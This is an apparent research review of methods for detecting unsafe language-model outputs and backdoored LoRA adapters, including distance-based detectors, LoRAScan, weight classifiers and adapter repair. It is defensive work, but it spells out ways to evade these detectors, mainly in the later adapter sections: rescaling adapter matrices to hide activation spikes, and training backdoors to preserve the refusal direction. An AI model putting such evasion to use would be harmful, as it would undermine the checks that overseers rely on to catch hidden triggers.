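The argument proves that no detector fitted only to safe examples can catch every kind of harm, but it does not show how often such a detector fails in practice. All the experiments on features used image models. A network that sorts photographs into three classes can ignore almost everything else about an image, whereas a language model must represent much more about a text to predict every next word. Li and colleagues' results improved slowly with larger networks and more varied pretraining. In their one test on language, which used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they tested scores based on output probabilities, not distances between features.

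Their standard of success also differs from a defender's. They count a missed image from a new source as a failure, but a defender would be happy to let a harmless response from a new source pass. Harmful responses can also come from the same source as safe ones, and even a perfect detector of new sources would miss those.

Feng and colleagues' weighted sum of a guard score and a distance partly addresses this problem, since the two scores may fail on different cases. Li and colleagues tried a similar sum of Mahalanobis distance and classifier confidence. It helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on wild species or unfamiliar objects. Adding the scores cannot help when the features overlap, because a classifier computes its confidence from the same features.

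### Comparing distances in language models

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* provides evidence from language models on the choice of metric. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each response, from a middle or later layer. They tested six models on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. For each model, they used about 206,000 safe examples to train the detector and to supply the safe test cases.

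Besides using the hidden states directly, the researchers converted them with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a longer list of numbers, here 16,384, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. Ideally each number, called a feature, stands for one recognisable concept. They grouped the safe examples into clusters, kept the features that were active most often, and scored each response by its distance from the nearest cluster's mean. They compared three distances: the sum of absolute differences, the Euclidean distance, and a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each cluster. The AUROCs, averaged over the three kinds of harm, were as follows.

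| Model | Hidden states, Mahalanobis | Sparse features, absolute differences | Sparse features, Euclidean | Sparse features, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.749 | 0.743 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.770 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.883 | 0.860 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.785 |

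On sparse features, Mahalanobis distance was the best of the three only for Gemma. It came second for GPT-oss and last for the other four models, although the researchers' summary also ranks it last for GPT-oss. They attribute the weak results to poor covariance estimates. For each cluster, the detector had to estimate a matrix for up to 400 features from an average of 1,600 to 3,300 examples, and on most models accuracy kept rising as the researchers increased the ridge.

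A single Gaussian on the hidden states avoids that problem and did better than the sparse version on every model except GPT-oss. On Gemma, it also did better than the simpler distances on sparse features. The table covers only runs with 100 features or more, but with 25 features the absolute differences reached 0.856, still below the Gaussian's 0.901. A more elaborate sparse method reached 0.904. The researchers chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, so all of these figures are probably a little optimistic.

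Within a cluster, safe and unsafe responses mostly activated the same features. On each model, the features active in most unsafe responses and those active in most safe ones had a median overlap of at least 94%. Unsafe responses differed in how strongly they activated these features. Harm therefore didn't appear as a concept absent from safe text, which a novelty detector might have been able to find.

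### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

The safe test examples behind those AUROCs came from the same sources as the calibration data. The researchers also tested harmless text from two new sources, HellaSwag (a test in which a model completes descriptions of everyday situations) and the requests for help in Anthropic's data. They used the detector based on absolute differences and set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe responses. They then adjusted the scores using a small labelled sample and tested again.

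| Model | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged | Unsafe responses flagged | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged after adjustment | Unsafe responses flagged after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 5.1% | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 77.7% |
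| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 68.1% |

Before the adjustment, the detector flagged a larger share of the unfamiliar harmless text than of the unsafe responses on five of the six models. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that text can be unusual without being unsafe. One of the two new sources consists of the same kind of prompt that Anthropic's researchers used to define normal behaviour in 2022.

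The recall before adjustment looks worse here than in another test of the same detector, where it caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe responses when the three kinds of harm counted equally. The table pools all unsafe responses, so missing one large category can probably bring recall close to zero.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found a similar problem in models that accept images as well as text. In a first, easy test, they fitted a Mahalanobis distance on the model's hidden states for 414 harmless prompts from one dataset, then tested it on the remaining prompts from that dataset and on three collections of jailbreaks. The AUROC was 0.994. Since all the harmless prompts came from one dataset, a detector could pass this test by recognising the dataset.

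Hua and colleagues then made the test harder for JailDAM, an earlier detector that also learns only from harmless inputs. JailDAM trains an autoencoder to reproduce their embeddings and flags any input it reproduces badly. When Hua and colleagues added harmless prompts from new sources, such as questions about medical images, its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 and its precision fell from 95% to 57%. Precision drops whenever a test contains more harmless cases, so the AUROC is the better evidence.

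Neither of these collapses involved a Mahalanobis distance, but both detectors learn what is normal from safe examples alone, as the distance does. Feng and colleagues' Swahili result shows that the distance can fail in the same way.

### Comparing with harmful examples

The remedy that Hua and colleagues propose is to measure how close a prompt is to known attacks as well as to harmless prompts. They fit a separate Gaussian to each dataset and compute

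score = distance to the nearest harmless dataset − distance to the nearest malicious dataset,

where both are unsquared Mahalanobis distances. Suppose an odd but harmless prompt lies 30 from the nearest harmless dataset and 45 from the nearest malicious one, while a jailbreak lies 20 from the harmless data and 12 from the malicious data. The plain distance ranks the harmless prompt as more suspicious. The contrastive scores are −15 and 8, which puts the jailbreak on top.

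Ren and colleagues' relative distance has the same form, with general web text in place of the attacks. Using attacks brings the score closer to the ratio p(w | harmful) / p(w | safe) in Bayes' rule, but the score is still an approximation because the exact ratio for two Gaussians uses squared distances and a correction for their different spreads. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator also uses Mahalanobis distance to both safe and unsafe prototypes.

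Labelled harmful examples also help to find the directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Hua and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical prompts to choose layers, such as one about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. Middle layers separated these pairs best. They then trained a small network to compress the hidden state at the end of the prompt from 4,096 numbers to 256 while pushing harmless and malicious prompts apart. Detection was better with this network than with principal components or all 4,096 numbers.

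In the harder test, which mixed several sources and held back one type of attack from training, the contrastive distance reached an AUROC of 0.986 with LLaVA, an open vision-language model. It caught 97.2% of attacks but flagged 15.2% of harmless prompts. With a Qwen model, it caught 98.2% and flagged 24.2%. Hua and colleagues set the thresholds to balance the two kinds of error, and a stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless prompts. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the LLaVA detector would catch about 78% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

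They also gave JailDAM a second autoencoder trained on malicious inputs, which raised its recall from 70.6% to 93.4% but lowered its false positive rate only from 27.1% to 24.4%. At these thresholds, training on malicious inputs improved the detection of attacks far more than it reduced false alarms on harmless prompts.

### Known harms and new ones

This remedy again requires examples of harm, which the distance was supposed to make unnecessary. Li and colleagues tested an image version by giving a classifier two ordinary classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an additional class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier correctly classified bottles and cans as "anything else" because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

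Hua and colleagues' detectors show the same pattern. They detected the type of jailbreak held back from training, which came from the same collection as two types they were trained on. But they missed attacks spread over several turns, in which each request looks harmless and the harmful aim emerges gradually. Detection improved dramatically after the researchers added 5 to 10 examples of these attacks to the training data.

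*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* uses a labelled sample to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. This adjustment appears to solve the problem almost completely, but the sample came from the same sources as the test data. It contained 1% of the unsafe responses (about 3,100) and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless text (about 540 examples). On every model, half of the unsafe responses fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless text fell into one to three different clusters. The adjustment could therefore succeed by learning which clusters each dataset falls into. It has not been shown to spare a third kind of harmless text or catch a new kind of attack.

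Even around ten labelled examples of each kind raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89, from between 0.27 and 0.75 with no labels. A defender who can find a handful of examples should use them, but the first few are hard to get when nobody has recognised the harm yet.

A contrastive score can discard a useful warning. Suppose a new kind of attack lies 60 from the nearest harmless dataset and 61 from the nearest malicious one. Its score is 60 − 61 = −1, which may well pass as harmless even though a distance of 60 is extreme. It is better to keep both distances, so that a system can refuse prompts close to known attacks and flag prompts far from every dataset for closer review.

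### Review instead of refusal

Defenders of Mahalanobis distance can reply that an alarm could send the response to a slower check, such as a human reviewer, rather than settle whether it is unsafe. A false alarm would then cause a short delay instead of a refused request.

This answers much of the objection, provided that the reviewers can keep up. When failures are rare, most alarms are false anyway, and unfamiliar harmless text adds more. If 5,000 of 100,000 safe responses were of an unfamiliar kind, then at the rates for Ministral in the table above, the detector would flag 4,750 of the familiar responses and 3,650 of the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar 5% of safe responses would produce 43% of the false alarms. Users who get such responses, perhaps because they write in a less common language, would face delays far more often than other users.

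*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* warns that operators who get too many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more harmful cases. The paper does not recommend replacing supervised detectors with unsupervised ones. It warns that an unsupervised detector used alone and without recalibration could be less safe than a well-calibrated supervised classifier when the data are stable.

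Review has an advantage over refusal because every reviewed alarm becomes a labelled example. A contrastive score could learn from the first cases of a new attack to catch the rest, but only if the distance flags some of those first cases. Feng and colleagues' detector missed nearly all of the insecure code, so reviewers would have had hardly any of it to label.

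## The case for inspecting the adapter itself

A defender who has the adapter can inspect it for problems instead of waiting for the model to produce strange text. A LoRA adapter affects the model only through its down-projection activations, the short vectors Ah. If these vectors were zero at every site, meaning every matrix that carries an adapter, the model would behave exactly like the base model. A backdoor therefore has to act through the short vectors at some site and some token.

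The output embedding mixes the adapter's effect with everything the base model has computed about the text. In Llama 2 7B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, while a rank-16 adapter computes only 16 per token at each site, so a disturbance that goes unnoticed in the hidden state may be obvious in the adapter. The formula does not guarantee this, because a trigger could produce short vectors well within their normal range, so the claim has to be tested by experiment.

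### Medical questions in Llama 2

Salimbeni and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector in 2024. They trained a rank-16 adapter for Llama 2 7B on MedMCQA, a set of about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They joined the short vectors from all 64 sites into one long vector and averaged it over the tokens of each question. They averaged the final layer's hidden states in the same way. For each kind of vector, they fitted a Gaussian to the training questions and tested whether the distance separated other MedMCQA questions from those in MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. They treated clinical knowledge, anatomy and biology as near OOD, and computer science and law as far OOD. The AUROCs were as follows.

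| MMLU subject | Perplexity | Final layer, plain distance | Final layer, relative distance | Short vectors, plain distance | Short vectors, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.651 | 0.428 | 0.688 | 0.814 | 0.828 |
| Anatomy | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| College biology | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.998 |
| Computer science | 0.587 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
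| Professional law | 0.712 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Both kinds of vector separated computer science and law from medicine almost perfectly. On clinical knowledge and anatomy, the final-layer vectors did worse than guessing, meaning the MMLU questions usually looked more typical of MedMCQA than MedMCQA's own questions did. The short vectors corrected this. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the 100th-nearest training question hardly changed the results for either kind of vector, so the improvement came from the features, not the distance measure.

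The relative distance closed much of the gap without using the adapter. With medical research questions as the background, it reached 0.730 on anatomy using the final layer, about the same as the plain distance using the short vectors. The short vectors are therefore most useful to a defender who has no suitable background data.

The comparison also changed both the type of vector and the layers used. The short vectors came from all 32 layers and the hidden states only from the last, which Li, Zhu and colleagues had found to be a poor layer for detecting odd sentences. Salimbeni and colleagues combined layers only for the short vectors because those vectors are so small. Joining the hidden states of all 32 layers would have produced 131,072 numbers. But they could have tested one middle layer, or replaced each trained matrix A with a random one of the same size. Without such a test, it is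 unclear how much of the advantage comes from the adapter rather than from including the earlier layers.

### Model updates and wrong answers

A company that rents a fine-tuned model may not know when the provider changes it. Comparing hashes of the weights shows only that something has changed, so Salimbeni and colleagues tested whether the distance could show how much. They saved their adapter after 500 training steps, fitted a Gaussian to its vectors for the medical questions, and compared these vectors with those from later versions on the same dataset. The short vectors were much more sensitive to further training than the final layer's, whose AUROC exceeded 0.8 only after about 1,000 more steps, or 32,000 more training examples.

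High sensitivity is not always desirable here, because the short vectors can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. For any invertible r by r matrix R,

(B R⁻¹)(R A) = B A.

An adapter with the matrices RA and BR⁻¹ therefore produces exactly the same outputs as the original, although its short vectors are RAh instead of Ah. This harmless change could look like a major update under the Gaussian fitted to the old version, even though the output embedding would stay the same.

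Salimbeni and colleagues also tested whether the distance could identify questions that the model answered wrongly. On MedMCQA, the AUROC was 0.531 with the short vectors and 0.528 with the final layer, and on the MMLU subjects both were between 0.509 and 0.523. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the four answers, scored 0.554 on MedMCQA. Combining entropy with the distance on the short vectors gave 0.589, the best result in the experiment. The printed formula for this combination adds a p-value to the entropy. The p-value falls as the distance grows, but a large distance should indicate an error, so the plus sign may be a misprint.

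The short vectors thus carried much information about a question's subject but almost none about whether the answer was right. This is discouraging for a defender who wants to catch bad answers to ordinary questions. However, this adapter was harmless, and its mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. An adapter learns a backdoor in training, so its short vectors are more likely to reflect it.

### Activation spikes in backdoored adapters

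In 2026, Obidov and colleagues tested this on adapters with real backdoors. Their detector, LoRAScan, looks for prompts in which a few tokens produce unusually large short vectors. At each site, let M be the length of the longest short vector in the prompt and ā the average length. The spike score is

s = M log(1 + M/ā).

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and every short vector has length 1. The score is log 2, or 0.69. If one token's vector grows to length 4, the average length rises only to 1.06, but the score rises to 6.25. If all 50 vectors had length 4, the score would be 2.77. The score is high when a spike is both large and confined to a few tokens, which is the pattern Obidov and colleagues expected from a trigger. A detector that averaged the vectors over the prompt, as Salimbeni and colleagues did, would mostly miss it.

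LoRAScan works as follows:

1. Run 40 clean prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, and compute the spike score at every site.
2. Keep the 5% of sites whose scores vary least across these prompts.
3. For a new prompt, standardise the score at each of these sites by its mean and standard deviation on the clean prompts, and average the results.
4. Reject the prompt if this average exceeds the threshold, which comes from the median-deviation rule.

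An adapter on seven matrices in each of 32 layers would have 224 sites, and LoRAScan would monitor 11 of them. It uses stable sites because a spike is easier to notice where clean prompts rarely cause one. Setup takes about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check takes about 30 milliseconds.

Like a Mahalanobis distance, the final score needs only safe examples, but it is a different measure. It ignores correlations between sites, and it keeps the signs of the deviations, so a low score at one site can cancel a high score at another.

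Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters from a public benchmark, covering five models, five attack methods and three kinds of harm. The triggers made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert negative phrases. Some triggers were single words or phrases, while others had several parts that all had to appear in a certain order. On 12,475 prompts with triggers and the same number without, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts and 3.41% of the clean ones. The best alternative overall, ONION, which searches the prompt for words that make it less fluent, rejected 72.1% and 5.6%. ConfGuard, which monitors the model's confidence while it writes, caught every prompt that triggered a refusal but at most 39.4% of the other triggered prompts on any model.

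The false alarm rate of 3.4% is far above the 0.1% that a threshold near the 99.9th percentile of clean scores should give. Estimating the threshold from only 40 prompts explains part of the excess, and the choice of sites probably explains more. The sites that vary least on those 40 prompts do so partly by chance, so they will vary more on new prompts. When Obidov and colleagues monitored a random 5% of sites instead, false alarms fell to 1.5%. Choosing the sites on one set of clean prompts and setting the threshold on another would remove this bias. The false alarm rate also ranged from 0.2% to 7.3% across models and tasks.

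All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the experiment does not show how often LoRAScan rejects prompts sent to a harmless adapter. An adapter for legal drafting might react strongly to legal terms that rarely occur in general instructions, and LoRAScan could wrongly flag these terms as triggers. Calibrating on prompts from the adapter's field should help.

LoRAScan also does not protect against an adapter that weakens refusals without a trigger. The DeepSeek adapters with jailbreak backdoors complied with 24.7% of harmful requests that contained no trigger, and adding LoRAScan left this figure unchanged. Obidov and colleagues say they meant to preserve such behaviour, since LoRAScan is a defence against backdoors only.

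### Where in the model the signal lies

The choice of which sites LoRAScan monitored mattered more than any other choice Obidov and colleagues tested. They also tried replacing the short vectors with the full-size vectors BAh that the adapter adds to the model's computation.

| Sites watched | Triggered prompts rejected, Ah | Clean prompts rejected, Ah | Triggered prompts rejected, BAh | Clean prompts rejected, BAh |
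|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most stable 5% | 98.5% | 3.4% | 92.3% | 3.4% |
| All | 81.2% | 2.3% | 75.2% | 2.3% |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 47.6% | 1.5% |
| First adapted layer | 48.2% | 1.1% | 40.4% | 1.2% |
| Last adapted layer | 12.4% | 1.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% |

A detector that watched only the last adapted layer missed nearly 88% of the triggered prompts. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on a model's final layer, but it does not measure how well an output embedding would detect them. The final hidden state also contains what the adapter added in earlier layers, whereas these scores cover only what it computed in the last one.

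Lelle found similar evidence by replacing some outputs of a backdoored adapter for Qwen2.5 1.5B with those from a harmless adapter. Each test replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix in four neighbouring layers. Before any replacement, the trigger worked on 73.3% of inputs. Replacing the outputs of the last matrix in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, reduced this to 3.3% when the layers were in the later middle of the 28-layer model. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrices never reduced it below 46.7%. The experiment used one pair of adapters and 30 inputs, so other backdoors may be in other matrices or layers.

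The comparison between Ah and BAh is the most direct evidence that the signal gets diluted. Expanding the short vectors to full size lowered performance by between six and eight percentage points, except in the last layer, where it made almost no difference. That loss is modest, and much smaller than the loss from monitoring the wrong sites. Obidov and colleagues also blame dilution for the poor results of defences that treat the adapter and base model as one system. But none of the three detectors they compared with LoRAScan measures distance between hidden states, so the Mahalanobis distance might do better or worse than these.

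### Detectors that read only the weights

A website that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters may want to screen them without running a model, which means detecting backdoors from the weights alone. Two properties of the product BA are useful for this. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the overall size of the change to the model's weights. Its singular values measure how strongly the change acts along separate directions, and a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of them above zero. For example, the singular values 4, 0, 0, 0 and 2, 2, 2, 2 both give a norm of 4, but in the first case the whole change is in one direction.

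Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Some were backdoored to let through any malicious prompt that began with a certain technical citation. For each adapter, Lelle computed the norm at all 196 sites, adjusted it for matrix size, and took the standard deviation across sites. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each model family on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Its 20 inputs describe the size of the change, its concentration in a few directions and the spread of its entries.

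| Detector and base model | Harmless adapters tested | Backdoored adapters tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in norms, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | AUROC 1.000 |
| Variation in norms, Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | AUROC 0.645 |
| Variation in norms, Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | AUROC 0.56 |
| Logistic regression, three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters | 150 | 150 | No errors |

The perfect result on the 1.5-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to be luck. If the statistic were uninformative, the four harmless adapters would all score below the 30 backdoored ones only once in 46,376 times. But four harmless adapters are too few to set a threshold, because a fifth trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above all four.

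On the 7-billion-parameter model, the norms depended more on the random seed used in training than on the backdoor. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70, and the best caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm. The backdoors worked better in the larger model, where 15 poisoned training examples were enough for a success rate of 96%. On the Llama model, four other statistics separated the adapters perfectly. But there were only three adapters of each kind, so an uninformative statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

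The logistic regression had a stronger test, but zero errors on 50 harmless adapters per model family is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 5.8%. The test adapters also closely resembled the training adapters, since they came from the same datasets and used the same two triggers. They appear to have modified only one layer of the model, whereas most adapters modify many.

The two studies' results conflict on which features of the weights best reveal a backdoor. Lelle found that norms worked best and that measures of concentration were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was the weakest of five kinds of feature, averaging 0.57 to 0.61, while concentration reached 0.75 to 0.83. This may be because Lelle's harmless adapters were all trained on the same task, so their norms hardly varied. The other study's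 harmless adapters were trained on eight datasets, including maths, coding and sentiment, and differences in norm between tasks may have hidden the backdoor's effect.

The largest test is in *PEFTGuard*, where Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 harmless and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier directly on the weights. They report accuracy of 99% on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on adapters that generate text. The classifier also recognised backdoors from attack methods, adapter types and ranks that were absent from its training data. This is better evidence of generality than either smaller study provides, but it doesn't cover new base models, where Lelle's statistic failed.

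Lelle concludes that testing behaviour is more reliable across models than reading weights. The behavioural test puts about 40 phrases in front of malicious prompts and measures how often each phrase gets the prompts past the classifier. With a threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it correctly classified all seven adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model and all four for Llama. It works best when some of the phrases share words with the trigger. When none did, its recall on the original model was 83% to 87%, with no false alarms.

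### What the defender needs

LoRAScan needs the adapter's matrix A, which a merged model no longer contains separately. A defender who has both the merged weights and the original base weights can subtract the base weights to get (α/r)BA, apart from rounding. That is enough for detectors based on norms or singular values. The defender can also split the product into two new matrices, but there are infinitely many ways to do so, and the lengths of the resulting short vectors depend on which one is chosen.

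This matters for LoRAScan because an attacker can also choose the split. Suppose that in a rank-2 adapter, the first coordinate of the short vector is usually about 1 and the second varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. A trigger produces the vector (1, 4), with a length of 4.12. The attacker divides the second row of A by 40 and multiplies the second column of B by 40. The adapter behaves exactly as before, but the trigger now produces (1, 0.1), with a length of 1.005, so the spike disappears. This works only if the trigger pushes the short vectors in a direction that clean prompts rarely do. Obidov and colleagues mention that an attacker might train an adapter to avoid spikes, but did not test this or any other attack designed to evade LoRAScan.

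A Mahalanobis distance on the short vectors would not be fooled in this way. If z = Ah has mean μ and covariance S, then Rz has mean Rμ and covariance RSRᵀ, and

(Rz − Rμ)ᵀ (R S Rᵀ)⁻¹ (Rz − Rμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix R cancels in the Mahalanobis distance, so in the example the second coordinate is 40 standard deviations from its mean both before and after the attacker's change. The covariance matrix would be easy to estimate because a rank-16 site has only 16 coordinates. Running 40 prompts of 50 tokens gives 2,000 vectors, although vectors from the same prompt are not independent. Salimbeni and colleagues used this distance on a harmless adapter, and Obidov and colleagues used a different score on backdoored ones. Neither group tried the distance on a backdoored adapter, where catching a brief spike would probably require scoring tokens one at a time.

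The weight-based detectors depend on reference adapters. Lelle's statistic needs harmless adapters trained on the same base model at the same rank, and the two trained classifiers also need backdoored examples. These examples come from known attacks, so the classifiers, like guard models, may miss new ones. Sun and colleagues tested their classifier against five ways of disguising an adapter, such as adding random noise to its weights, and report that it still worked well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not know about their detector. They suggest that an attacker who does could spread the change over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

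### Repairing a suspect adapter

A defender may want to keep using a suspect adapter for its legitimate purpose. Sun and colleagues found that fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean ones, reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%, and the resulting model was 96.1% accurate on clean inputs.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects the hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights. In each of the last eight layers, it computes a refusal direction, the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, both with and without the adapter. It then adds a fixed vector that points mainly along the base model's refusal direction. Comparing the two refusal directions might help detect backdoors, although the method does not do this itself. In one comparison, five backdoored adapters moved the refusal direction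 much further than a harmless one did, even though none of the prompts contained a trigger. This shift was visible in full hidden states, after averaging over many prompts. All five backdoors were designed to defeat refusals, so one that inserts advertisements might not cause a similar shift.

The repair is only partial. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 76.8% to 39.0%, while accuracy on school maths problems fell from 72.3% to 70.3%. Huo and colleagues also trained backdoored adapters to keep the refusal direction close to that of the base model. The repair reduced the attack success rate of these adapters by only 21.5% in relative terms, compared with 55.6% for ordinary backdoored adapters. The modified adapters were about as good at maths as before.

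## Does an adapter's misbehaviour show in the output embedding?

Strictly speaking, an adapter's misbehaviour has to show in the output embedding, but the change can be small. A language model computes each token's probabilities from the final layer's hidden state, and adapters usually leave that step alone, so an adapter can't change a response's wording without changing at least one final-layer hidden state. If two words are almost equally likely, however, a slight change is enough to swap one for the other, and averaging over 200 tokens makes the change smaller still. Whether a detector catches the change depends on how large it is compared with the normal variation among safe responses.

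### How large the shift has to be

Suppose safe embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with mean μ and covariance S, and an adapter moves an embedding from w to w + v. If u stands for w − μ, the squared distance becomes

(u + v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u + v) = uᵀ S⁻¹ u + 2vᵀ S⁻¹ u + vᵀ S⁻¹ v.

The term uᵀ S⁻¹ u is the squared distance without the adapter, which averages d. The term 2vᵀ S⁻¹ u averages zero, because u does. The average squared distance therefore rises by

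δ² = vᵀ S⁻¹ v,

where δ is the length of the shift in standard deviations. For example, a shift of length 10 along an eigenvector with variance 4 has δ = 10/2 = 5.

With 4,096 dimensions, the chi-square rule puts the 1% threshold at about 4,310, which is 214 above the average for safe responses. About half of the shifted responses exceed this threshold when δ² is about 214, a shift of about 14.6 standard deviations.

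A defender who knows the direction of v can do much better by measuring only how far each response lies in that direction:

t = vᵀ S⁻¹ (w − μ) / δ.

Over safe responses, t has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so 99% of them score below 2.33. The adapter adds δ to t, and half of the shifted responses pass the threshold when δ is only 2.33. With both thresholds set to flag 1% of safe responses, the two tests compare as follows:

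| Length of the shift (δ) | Flagged by the full distance | Flagged by the test in the known direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 2% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 11% | practically all |
| 14.6 | 50% | practically all |
| 20 | 97% | practically all |

The full distance does worse because the shift has to stand out against random variation in all 4,096 directions. The length the shift needs to stand out grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of dimensions, from 4.7 standard deviations for 32 dimensions to 7.5 for 256.

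The defender's direction can be rough. If its correlation with the true shift is r, after scaling each direction by its spread, the adapter adds rδ to t instead of δ. The test then needs a shift of 2.33/r, which is still less than 14.6 as long as r is above 0.16. A random direction would be useless, since its correlation is typically about 0.016, but a defender might learn a rough direction from a known backdoored adapter or from the difference between refusals and compliant answers. However, the test misses any misbehaviour that shifts the embedding in other directions.

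Averaging also helps detect an adapter that shifts every response in the same way. The average of 200 embeddings varies about 14 times less than a single embedding, so a common shift of about one standard deviation is enough to detect if the defender knows the mean and covariance accurately. Averaging can reveal a general change in behaviour but not a dormant backdoor.

These calculations assume that the shift doesn't depend on the response. If an adapter pulls unusual responses towards the mean, the term 2vᵀ S⁻¹ u is negative and the distance may fall. An adapter that halved every deviation from the mean would cut the squared distance to a quarter. A backdoor that answers every triggered prompt with the same bland sentence could reduce the distance in this way.

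### Calibrating with the adapter on or off

A defender can generate the calibration responses with the suspect adapter switched on or off, and each choice hides something. With the adapter on, a constant shift v moves the calibration mean to μ + v. A new response then deviates from the mean by

(w + v) − (μ + v) = w − μ,

so the shift disappears from the score, however large it is. An adapter that slips advertising into every answer would look normal by its own standard. A backdoor can still raise the score, because the calibration prompts don't contain its trigger.

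With the adapter off, the score keeps the constant shift, but it also keeps the shift from a harmless adapter. If a medical adapter moved every embedding by 14.6 standard deviations because of its clinical style, the detector would flag half of its responses.

Calibrating a detector with the adapter on can fail if the adapter also misbehaves on clean prompts. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) calibrated a detector on 200 clean prompts run through each backdoored model. Two of the 56 backdoored models had learned to produce the attacker's negative responses even without a trigger. On these models, the hidden states for triggered and clean prompts nearly overlapped, and the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts. The paper left both models out of its main averages because the method assumes a backdoor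 that stays dormant on clean prompts. That is reasonable for a backdoor detector, and ordinary testing would probably expose such a model, but a defender who relied on the distance alone would have missed both.

### Safe prompts, harmful prompts and a paired control

Another problem is that every calibration prompt is safe. A request for help with a burglary differs from all of them, so it may score high whether the model refuses or complies. This also affects the output embedding, because each hidden state in the response depends partly on the prompt.

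Min and colleagues measured the effect on models with no adapter. Their detector flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests sent to Llama 3 8B, 65% of those sent to Qwen2.5 7B and 92% of those sent to Qwen2.5 14B. It also flagged 13.0%, 16.5% and 22.0% of clean prompts, respectively. The detector uses the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so these results can't depend on the answer.

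With output embeddings, the detector could even rank a refusal as more anomalous than a fluent, harmful answer, because responses to safe prompts contain few refusals. An adapter that removed the model's refusals might then raise fewer alarms than the original model.

The remedy is a paired control, in which the defender runs the same prompt with the adapter on and off. Suppose the average squared distances are as follows and the threshold is 4,310:

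| Prompts | Adapter off | Harmless adapter on | Refusal-removing adapter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4,100 | 4,150 | 4,150 |
| Harmful | 4,600 | 4,650 | 5,000 |

Turning on the harmless adapter raises the score by 50 on both safe and harmful prompts. Turning on the other adapter raises it by 50 on safe prompts and 400 on harmful ones, and the extra 350 is evidence that this adapter treats harmful prompts differently. Both adapters seem to misbehave if we look only at the scores on harmful prompts with the adapter on.

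Comparing the embeddings is better than comparing the distances, because a refusal and a harmful answer may lie equally far from the mean in different directions. The defender computes

Δ = w_on − w_off

for each prompt, estimates the mean and covariance of Δ on safe prompts, and measures the Mahalanobis distance of each new Δ from that mean. Any constant shift goes into the mean of Δ, which the defender can compare separately with those of trusted adapters.

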